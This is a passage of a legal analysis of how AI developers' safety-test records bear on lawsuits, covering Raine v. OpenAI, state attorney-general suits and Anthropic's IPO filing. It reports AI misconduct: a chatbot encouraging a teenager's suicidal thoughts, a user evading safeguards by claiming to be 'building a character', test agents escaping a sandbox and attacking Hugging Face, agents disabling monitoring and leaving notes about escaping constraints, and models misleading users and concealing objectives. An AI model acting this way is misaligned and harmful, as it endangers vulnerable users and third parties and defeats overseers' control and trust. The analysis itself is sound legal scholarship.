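On the day the parents sued, OpenAI also acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. The parents therefore allege that OpenAI either found the problem in its shortened testing and released GPT-4o anyway, or found it in the months after release and kept the product on the market. Internal records could show which, if either, is true.

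Adam died 11 months after the launch, and OpenAI kept changing the model during that time. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for another user, Michael Lines, describes updates in November 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI could therefore argue that what happened in one week of May 2024 had little to do with the replies Adam received the following spring. The parents could respond that OpenAI should have run new tests after each major update, and ask to see them.

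### The coordinated cases and the claim against Microsoft

Several similar suits followed. In December 2025, California's Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider whether to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases (JCCP 5431), according to *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a guide from Arnold & Porter, a law firm that defends companies. Coordination would put the cases before one judge, who could decide their common questions about evidence and law.

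When Arnold & Porter wrote in February 2026, the court in Raine had not decided whether OpenAI owed the family a duty, whether GPT-4o was defective, or whether it caused Adam's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) indicates that it was still unsettled late in the year whether the law can hold the company responsible.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight lawsuits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

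In one of the California suits, filed in December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued both OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate investor. Adams's son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Microsoft's investment alone would not prove this, so the estate would need evidence that Microsoft had the power to stop the launch and that its staff saw the testing schedule or the results. In the Lines complaint, Tech Justice Law describes Microsoft as an investor and cloud supplier but does not name it as a defendant.

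### Design defects and safer alternatives

A company cannot defend itself against a strict liability claim merely by showing that it tested carefully, because the dispute is about the product. Test records still matter as evidence of how dangerous the product is and whether another design would have been safer.

In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), falling lumber had injured the operator of a construction loader. The California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. The claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test some other states also use. Or the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In weighing the two, the jury may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's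 cost and drawbacks would have been.

A missing test hurts the developer more in a California design-defect suit than in a negligence suit, because the burden of proof shifts. In a negligence suit, gaps in the evidence tend to hurt the claimant. But once a California design-defect claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the developer must justify the design, which may be hard if it never measured the risk.

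The Raines propose an alternative design that OpenAI had already used. A company's earlier use of a design is strong evidence that the design is feasible. From 2022, they say, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced these with guidelines that told ChatGPT to give users in distress space to feel heard, direct them to support and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents also allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and stopped the conversation, so OpenAI could have done the same when users discussed suicide.

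It is harder to prove that the older design was safer. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and receives only a refusal may feel rejected and not look for help elsewhere. OpenAI could also argue that refusals would not have protected Adam. His parents accept that he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI wrote that models trained mainly to refuse can be brittle when users obscure their intent.

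The most useful evidence would come from running the same long conversations under both sets of guidelines and having clinicians rate the replies without knowing which guidelines produced them. If the newer guidelines produced safer replies, OpenAI would have a good answer to the claim. If the older ones did, the parents could argue that OpenAI had given up a safer design. If OpenAI changed the guidelines without making this comparison, it would have to defend the change with expert opinion gathered after the death.

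OpenAI might also argue that no safer model was available in 2024, since even its next model was not clearly better. When it compared the fast version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on the newer test, the improvements it singled out as statistically significant concerned illicit activity, not self-harm. This argument would be a weaker answer to the parents' proposal to end dangerous conversations, because a company can do that without a better model.

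### Warnings based on test results

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that was known or knowable when it sold the product. A test result can establish that the risk was knowable and show how specific the warning should have been. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" might be a reasonable warning from a company that knows only that language models are unreliable, but a company that has measured a decline in its safeguards during long conversations could warn users about that decline.

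In its defence, OpenAI cites its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and state that people use it at their own risk. These terms would not have told Adam's parents that the safeguards might weaken as a conversation grew longer. The 100 or more messages directing Adam to seek help warned about the danger he was in, not about the chatbot's weaknesses. They are probably more useful to OpenAI as evidence that its safeguards worked at least some of the time.

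The family must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. Arnold & Porter expect defendants to contest this, and note that a warning's visibility, timing and repetition often matter more than its presence in the terms of service. A teenager in crisis may well ignore a warning that his parents might heed, so a claimant would have a stronger case if a parent would have seen the missing warning.

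### Tests that nobody ran

A developer can also be careless by not testing enough. In Borel v. Fibreboard (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis and cancer sued the companies whose asbestos products he had handled for decades. There was evidence that none of them had ever tested how its product affected insulation workers. The federal appeals court upheld a verdict in his favour, holding that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field and must do an amount of testing "commensurate with the dangers involved".

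Courts often treat a failure to test as part of a claim about design or warnings rather than as a separate wrong, because skipping a test does not by itself injure anyone. The claimant must show what the test would have found and what a careful company would then have done. If a developer skipped a test that its model would have passed, skipping it caused no harm.

For most products, the claimant has to reconstruct the missing result from later research. With an AI model, though, an expert can run the missing test years later if the developer has kept the version that the injured person used. The expert would also need the system prompt and any filters active at the time. In Raine, such a test would be much better evidence than the 73.5% score, because it could use the right version of GPT-4o and conversations as long as Adam's.

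A developer can respond that no company can test everything, and that in early 2024 few people foresaw users confiding in a chatbot for hours a day. But foresight matters less for the months that followed, because a company that can see how people use its product has reason to test for that use, even if it did not expect it at launch.

### Industry custom, technical standards and a company's own rules

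A jury judging whether a developer tested enough will want to know what other developers did. If most of OpenAI's rivals also relied on single prompts in early 2024, that would help OpenAI by suggesting that experts at several companies thought such tests adequate. It would not be a complete defence, however, because in The T.J. Hooper, the 1932 tugboat case, Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device. Longer test conversations, like the radio the tugboat lacked, cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

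Custom can also change quickly. By 2026, Anthropic was using simulated users to test its models over long conversations about suicide. A claimant could use this practice to show what a developer should do in 2026, but it would be unfair to judge a May 2024 launch by it.

Industry custom has a narrower use in strict liability, where the company's care is not at issue. In Kim v. Toyota (2018), a driver argued that his pickup truck was defective because electronic stability control was not standard equipment. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to let the jury hear that no competitor made it standard on similar trucks. The court held that such evidence may help a jury judge the trade-offs in a design, but that a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because its competitors' products were equally dangerous. A chatbot developer might similarly be able to show that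 its rivals had abandoned flat refusals, if it used this as evidence that refusals have serious drawbacks.

Technical standards are often too general. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework advises developers to measure the risks of their systems but lets them choose the tests. A claimant can use it to argue that a reasonable company would have tested for harm to vulnerable users, but it offers little help in deciding whether 200 test conversations were enough, or whether they should have lasted ten messages or 500.

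A company's own safety framework can be more specific. Courts generally allow claimants to use a defendant's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, as the California Supreme Court did with a police department's driving rules in Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles (1968). These rules do not set the legal standard, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. If every departure from an ambitious policy counted as negligence, companies would have a reason to write weaker policies.

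The Raines allege that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by specialists and outside auditors, and that employees were "dismayed" to see the company treat the process as an afterthought. If true, this would be evidence of general haste, but the framework was about catastrophic risks. Evidence that OpenAI had ignored an internal rule requiring long test conversations about self-harm would be far more damaging.

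The families also argue that OpenAI took on a duty to protect users when it set up safety teams and publicly emphasised users' wellbeing. Arnold & Porter say that courts have not accepted such a broad duty, and that these claims will probably depend on how specific the company's promises were and whether anyone relied on them. A promise to test every new version for suicide risk would be easier to enforce than a statement that safety comes first.

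### Letting a malfunction reach the jury

All these arguments require the claimant to understand a developer's testing well enough to criticise it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes removing this requirement for the worst failures. If a claimant proved that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge would let the jury decide whether the developer was negligent, even if the claimant had no expert witness or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer.

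Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, builds on two existing rules. Many states let juries infer a product defect from an obvious malfunction. In negligence law, a similar rule called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") lets juries infer carelessness from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by.

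He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions when it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it violates users' or other people's clear expectations of safety. He writes that a model that encourages a user to commit suicide has malfunctioned under either definition.

His main practical reason is that claimants may struggle to find experts. Developers employ many of the people who best understand these models, and former employees may still own shares. Independent testing organisations depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason not to testify against developers. A family could obtain all the test records in discovery and still find nobody qualified and willing to explain them to a jury.

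The proposal is weaker for isolated failures, however. Barrels seldom fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless, but language models sometimes give terrible replies even after careful testing. The developer of a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations might have done everything a reasonable company could do, and a jury that saw only that reply would have little basis for deciding whether the developer was careless. The inference of carelessness is stronger when a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts for weeks, because competent testing is more likely to reveal a persistent pattern than a single rare reply.

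If courts adopted the rule, claimants would no longer need test records to reach a jury in the worst cases, but the records would still affect who won. The developer would probably rely on them most, to show that it had tested for this kind of failure and responded sensibly. The claimant would use them to contradict that account or seek punitive damages. For less extreme behaviour, such as a chatbot that is too agreeable, the claimant would still have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way.

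### A flaw that the developer cannot fix

The law is hardest to apply to a developer that tests more than its rivals, finds a flaw it cannot fix and releases the model with a warning. Suppose its rivals test their models in a few hundred short conversations about self-harm, while this company runs 5,000 long ones. It finds that after the 50th message, 2% of the replies are harmful. It retrains the model three times without fixing the problem. The company publishes the result, tells users that the safeguards may weaken in long conversations and releases the model. A teenager later dies after a conversation of 300 messages.

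The claimant could not reasonably argue that this company tested too little, so they would attack the decision to launch. "Cannot fix" usually means that the company could not train the model to stop making the mistake. It could still have ended conversations about suicide at the 50th message and given the user a human contact, kept teenagers off the product, or had staff review flagged conversations. It could have used its own test results to help choose the message limit. If one of these measures was cheap and effective, the failed retraining would be a poor excuse for not using it.

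A warning would not make up for leaving out such a measure. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts says a manufacturer should adopt a reasonable safer design instead of relying on a warning, because people overlook or ignore warnings. This reasoning applies especially to people in a suicidal crisis.

If no such measure would have worked, the developer has a much better case. An earlier Restatement recognised products that are "unavoidably unsafe", with the rabies vaccine as its main example. The vaccine could cause serious harm, but rabies kills, so a manufacturer that prepared the vaccine properly and gave an adequate warning was not liable merely because it was dangerous. California has applied this reasoning to prescription drugs, which reach patients through a doctor. Extending it to a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone would be difficult, but a developer could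 make a similar argument when a jury weighs the product's benefits against its risks. The developer would need evidence of those benefits, such as evidence that people in distress sought help because the chatbot encouraged them to.

The developer would therefore be in the strongest position if it limited long conversations about suicide, showed the warning when a user approached the limit and kept records of the other measures it had tried. If it did none of this, its extra testing might leave it looking worse at trial than a rival with the same flaw and no record of it. The rival would also be at risk, because once the developer publishes its result, a claimant suing the rival can use it as evidence that the flaw was discoverable, that a test for it was practical and that the rival should have run one.

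## When public safety claims differ from test results

A state attorney general can sue a developer for deception if it finds a flaw in its chatbot, keeps the result to itself and advertises the chatbot as safe, even if the chatbot has never hurt anyone. A developer that publishes the flaw and warns users may still face a negligence suit, but it is hard to accuse it of hiding the problem. Between June and November 2026, 11 states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, largely over whether its safety claims matched what it knew or should have found out.

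### How deception differs from negligence

A negligence claim is about how a company tested, designed and released its product, while a deception claim is about what it told people. A company that barely tests its chatbot is careless but not dishonest if it says so, and a company that misreports its test results deceives people even if it tested thoroughly.

Many states take their reasonable-consumer test for deception from a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission. California's Unfair Competition Law bars "fraudulent" business practices, but the state only has to show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public. It does not have to show that the company knew the statement was false or that anybody believed it.

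Test records can help a state show that a public statement was untrue, even if no executive read the records. What the company knew still affects how much it pays. A California judge can consider whether the misconduct was wilful when setting a penalty. Florida can collect civil penalties only for wilful violations, but under its statute a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

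In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading communications about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The instructions sold with the mesh listed some complications but left out serious long-term ones that the company knew about. The penalties were $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications, such as brochures and copies of the instructions. The state did not have to prove that any particular patient had relied on them.

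### Specific claims, vague praise and half-truths

Companies can generally make vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery. In Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed (1997), competitors sued a company over its advertisements for slow-growing grass. A federal appeals court held that the slogan "Less is More" was puffery, but that "50% Less Mowing" was specific and measurable enough to be false. The company had based the figure on tests, and the court held that its competitors could win by showing either that the tests were unreliable or that they did not prove the claim.

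The table applies this distinction to the imaginary chatbot that replied harmfully in 12 of 200 difficult test conversations.

| What the company says | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about your wellbeing" | Puffery, because no test could contradict it |
| "Replied safely in 99% of our suicide tests" | False, because the log shows 94% |
| "Tested in 200 conversations with users in distress" | True, but possibly misleading, because many readers would assume that the chatbot passed |
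| "Safe for people in distress" | Disputed, because the parties would argue about what reasonable readers take "safe" to mean |

The third statement may be a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Complete silence is harder to challenge in court. In Daugherty v. American Honda (2006), a California appeal court held that an omission is deceptive only if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the omitted fact. A developer that publishes nothing about self-harm might therefore avoid a deception claim in California, although it could still be liable for failing to warn. Leaving out bad results becomes much riskier once the developer advertises its good ones.

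A claim can also be deceptive because the company never ran a test. The Federal Trade Commission holds that a company making an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If a developer calls its chatbot safe for teenagers without checking how it treats them, the claim is deceptive under this rule even if the chatbot later turns out to be safe. Florida's consumer protection law requires courts to give great weight to the commission's interpretations. In California, private claimants have to prove that an advertisement is false, but the attorney general can demand the evidence behind factual claims.

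### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Agents running on the models, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test.

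In the chatbot cases, a test may have recorded a danger that later reached users. In this one, the test itself harmed an outsider.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards it uses in its public products, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

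The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI says it discovered the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state says OpenAI later admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

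OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says that it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta alleges that it has not, and his office says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

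Much will depend on exactly what OpenAI said before the attack, but the introduction to the state's complaint paraphrases most of the assurances instead of quoting them. A judge might treat a vague phrase like "robust monitoring" as puffery. The July records could contradict a more specific promise, such as that test environments had no internet connection or that staff supervised every test.

The state's deception claim seems stronger about how OpenAI contained its models than about how the models behaved. Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive partly because its models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. But OpenAI had already published some findings of this kind. For example, its GPT-5 system card reported in 2025 that its models sometimes misled users about what they had done. People who had read about this behaviour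 could hardly claim that OpenAI had hidden it, but they would have had more reason to rely on a promise that the tests were secure.

To show that OpenAI's May statement was false when OpenAI made it, the state would need evidence that the test environment was already insecure then, or that OpenAI repeated the statement after its agents had escaped. The environment's failure in July would not be enough by itself. Logs from the weeks before the attack would therefore be especially useful. They would also be evidence of wilfulness if they showed that OpenAI ignored warning signs. If OpenAI merely missed those signs, its assurances could still have been misleading, but the case for a high penalty would be weaker.

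Bonta also cites two later disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are evidence of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but they don't show that the company knew about those weaknesses before July.

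The gap between 80 incidents and 27 supports a different allegation, that OpenAI misled the public after the attack. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, that claim was false or at least a half-truth. If it presented them as examples, or found the others later, the state's argument is much weaker. The two figures may also be based on different definitions. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into another company's servers might both count as a loss of control, but a company could reasonably announce only the second.

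### Whether promises about testing are consumer claims

OpenAI could argue that consumer protection law covers its statements about ChatGPT, but not its statements about experiments on models that nobody can buy. California's Supreme Court considered a similar argument in Kasky v. Nike (2002). Nike had used press releases and letters to defend itself against accusations that workers in its suppliers' factories endured abusive conditions. The court held that Nike's statements could be commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is misleading, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to keep its customers. The parties later settled.

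OpenAI's assurances about secure testing resemble Nike's statements about its factories, because some customers might avoid a company that tests hacking agents carelessly, just as some avoid shoes made in sweatshops. This argument is stronger for a page aimed at customers than for a technical paper aimed at researchers.

Pusateri's point about other labs is probably a better defense against the allegation that OpenAI was careless than the allegation that it deceived people. If every lab struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI may have been no less careful than its rivals. But if OpenAI knew how common the problem was, it had less reason to assure the public that its own tests were secure.

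California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant. Counting misleading communications, as the court did with Johnson & Johnson, could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, return money it improperly obtained and obey a court order to change its practices. Some of these requests could survive even if the deception claim failed, because the Unfair Competition Law also bars "unlawful" and "unfair" practices and the state has added a public nuisance claim. (California's frontier AI law has its own rule against false statements about catastrophic risk.)

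### What the other states allege

Other attorneys general had begun to collect evidence about the attack in August. In a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), 15 of them told Altman that OpenAI had been "on notice" of the risks. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They also cited people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data.

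If these reports are accurate and an employee read the notes before July, the notes would be strong evidence that someone at OpenAI had reason to worry. The struggle to keep up with data is better evidence that the company should have known of the risk (constructive knowledge) than that it did know (actual knowledge). In their letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely. Eight of the 15 states have sued the company, although Florida did so before the letter.

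Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, mainly over the company's marketing. In its complaint, the state objects to messages telling parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, to advertisements that show it helping with farming, car repairs and health, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Attorney General James Uthmeier also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

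Florida cites outside research to show that ChatGPT is unreliable. One international study found problems in about 45% of chatbots' answers to questions about the news, and a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations found some wildly false claims. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots, so it is not ChatGPT's own error rate. It is also of little use in judging whether ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, but is more relevant to the claim that ChatGPT is a trustworthy source of information. Outside research can show that an advertisement was misleading, but Florida would need the warning itself to show that OpenAI suppressed one.

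One statement on Florida's list closely resembles the mowing claim in Southland Sod. OpenAI wrote that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance by a significant margin on "realistic data science tasks". Errors in news answers do not contradict that claim. Florida would have to show that the data science test was unreliable or did not prove what OpenAI said it did.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They allege that the company created a false impression of safety through its nonprofit status, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

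Different records would be relevant to each of these. A parent might reasonably take an age rating to mean that the company had checked whether the app suited a 13-year-old, so its test results for younger users would be direct evidence. The pledge was a promise, and breaking a promise is not necessarily deceptive. The states would have a stronger claim if OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or kept advertising it after deciding not to honor it. Records of how OpenAI allocated computing power would be better evidence of this than any safety test.

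The eight states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, how easily users can get around some safeguards, and whistleblowers who say that OpenAI released models after too little safety testing. Iowa has added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The whistleblowers' accounts would best support a deception claim if OpenAI had told the public that its testing was thorough. OpenAI said in response to the October suits that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

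Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that ChatGPT "often gives harmful advice" and is addictive to children. Supporting the word "often" requires evidence of how frequently ChatGPT gives harmful advice in ordinary use. A representative sample of real conversations would be much better evidence of this than red-teaming results, and OpenAI is the party most likely to have one.

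### Risk statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Under *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic and existing shareholders would sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of roughly $58 billion to $64 billion.

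Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even if it did not know about the error. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court contrasted section 11's coverage of omissions with the general rule against securities fraud, holding that silence alone does not violate that rule's provision on misleading statements.

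The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that misaligned behaviour by models it uses internally could undermine its safety research.

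A warning that something "may" or "could" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept referring investors to general warnings that such problems could occur. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors' claims over those statements go forward. By the same reasoning, "may decline" would be a fair description if Anthropic's researchers expected their measurements to become less reliable, but it could mislead if their tests had already shown a serious decline. No court has found that Anthropic's statements misled anyone.

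The company can reduce this risk by updating its filing as its evidence changes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models. An investor could compare the dates of the estimates and the warning.

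A filing can also draw criticism for its emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". An investor might contrast the filing with the views of Anthropic's staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over AI risk in September, and Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with him.

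These differences would probably make a weak case, because Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and anyone can look up Amodei's estimate. An unpublished test result would be a better basis for a suit, even against a statement of opinion. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, "We believe our safeguards are effective" could be misleading if the company had not disclosed a recent test in which they failed.

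### Whether a candid system card protects the developer

Some developers may worry that reporting a failed test in a system card only trades one kind of liability for another. The disclosure makes it harder to accuse the company of deception, but it also gives an injured person evidence that the company knew about the danger.

The protection is only partial, because few ordinary users read system cards. In Williams v. Gerber (2008), the packaging of a children's snack showed several fruits that the snack did not contain. Gerber pointed to the ingredient list on the side of the box, but a federal appeals court held that reasonable consumers should not have to check the small print to correct a misleading picture on the front. A technical document on a developer's website would be even less likely to correct an advertisement telling parents that a chatbot is safe. It would be a stronger defense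 against a claim by a customer such as a hospital, whose staff might be expected to read it before signing a contract.

The worry that published results will help prove what a company knew is also partly right. The Raines quote OpenAI's GPT-5 system card in their complaint, and Bonta uses OpenAI's reports about its own monitoring. But claimants may obtain unpublished results through discovery, so publishing them mainly makes the evidence available earlier and more cheaply. Hiding results can make the company look worse, because a jury deciding punitive damages may treat concealment as a sign that the company knew it was doing wrong.

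Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models. It cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but added that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone harmed in a similar incident later could use this disclosure to show that Anthropic already knew of the risk, but would still have to show that its response was inadequate. A state would find it difficult to argue that Anthropic had concealed the change.

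A candid card gives the least protection to a company that reports a serious flaw, does nothing about it and keeps advertising the product as safe. An attorney general could use the card to show that the advertising was misleading, and an injured user could use it to show that the company knew about the danger.

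## How test records reach a court, and what keeps them out

To use a developer's test records, a claimant must obtain them and persuade a judge to let the jury see them. Developers can object on several grounds, but most of these objections work poorly for routine safety tests. In the imaginary case, testers recorded harmful replies in 12 of 200 conversations in an internal report of 10 March. Suppose a user dies in June and his family sues the developer in a US federal court.

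The table lists the main federal rules that would apply to the report. The evidence rules come from U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, and the others are rules of civil procedure. Many chatbot suits, including Raine v. OpenAI, are in state courts, where the rules are similar but differ on some points that matter here.

| Step | Federal rule | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Civil Procedure 37(e) | Whether the company took reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it should have expected a suit |
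| Discovery or subpoena | Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), 34 and 45 | Whether the report is relevant, unprivileged and worth the cost of producing |
| Protective order | Civil Procedure 26(c) | Whether there is good cause to limit who sees it |
| Relevance | Evidence 401 | Whether it makes a fact that matters more or less probable |
| Hearsay | Evidence 801(d)(2) and 803(6) | Whether it is the opponent's own statement or a routine business record |
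| Expert testimony | Evidence 702 | Whether the expert's opinion probably rests on enough data and reliable methods |
| Unfair prejudice | Evidence 403 | Whether the danger of prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs the report's value as evidence |

### Keeping and obtaining the report

A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even before anyone files one. Sidley's *E-Discovery Update* (2023) describes Resolute Forest Products v. Greenpeace, in which a federal judge penalised several failures, including not turning off the automatic deletion of Skype messages. The penalties included an adverse inference, which lets jurors assume the missing material would have hurt the party that lost it. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can penalise the loss of electronic records only if nothing can restore or replace them. An adverse inference also requires proof that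 the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

An AI developer should also keep the model version, system prompt and filters that an expert would need to rerun the test. Storing them costs little compared with training a model, so a developer that deleted them after learning of the death would have trouble defending the deletion as reasonable.

The family's lawyers can then request every test of how the chatbot responds to suicidal users. They can also subpoena an outside evaluator. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would not normally excuse the evaluator from complying.

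Lawyers can also find out who opened a document. In August 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce data showing who had viewed and worked on dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. Similar data for the 10 March report could show that a member of the release committee opened it a week before the vote. That member would then find it harder to claim not to have known about the 6% failure rate, though opening the report doesn't prove they read that far.

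The developer will probably ask for a protective order, which would let the family's lawyers and experts read the report but not publish it. The developer may have good reasons to ask, especially if the report contains prompts that still defeat the chatbot's safeguards. But a protective order does not keep evidence from the jury, and judges are much less willing to allow secrecy at trial. Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears* reports that, before a 2026 trial over Meta's social media platforms, a federal judge called the number of the company's requests to seal documents "shocking" and "ridiculous". A judge would have more reason to seal a working attack prompt than a failure rate that embarrasses the developer.

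### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party uses to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The family can avoid the rule by using the report only to show that the developer had received a warning. The jury could then consider the report as evidence of what the developer knew, but not as proof that the failure rate was 6%.

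The family can rely on Rule 801(d)(2) to prove the rate itself. Under that rule, a statement by a party's employee on a matter within the scope of the job is not hearsay when the opponent uses it against that party. The tester's report qualifies even if no executive approved it. A hired red-teamer's report may also qualify if the red-teamer was acting as the company's agent, but an independent university study would not. The chatbot's own replies in the test log are not hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people. The family would still have to show that the log is genuine.

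The developer cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own good results. It would probably rely on Rule 803(6), which admits business records if someone with knowledge made them at about the time of the events, as a regular practice, and nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. A test that the developer runs on every model fits this description well, unlike one that it runs once to help it win a lawsuit. In Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train driver's statement about a crash because the railway's reports of this kind were mainly useful in litigation, not in running trains.

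An amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted, effective 1 December, may help claimants use the accounts of former staff. Suppose a red-teamer leaves the company, says in a recorded interview that the chatbot was not ready for release, and later testifies that it was ready. Previously, federal juries could use the interview only to judge whether to believe the testimony. Under the amendment, they can also treat it as evidence that the chatbot was not ready.

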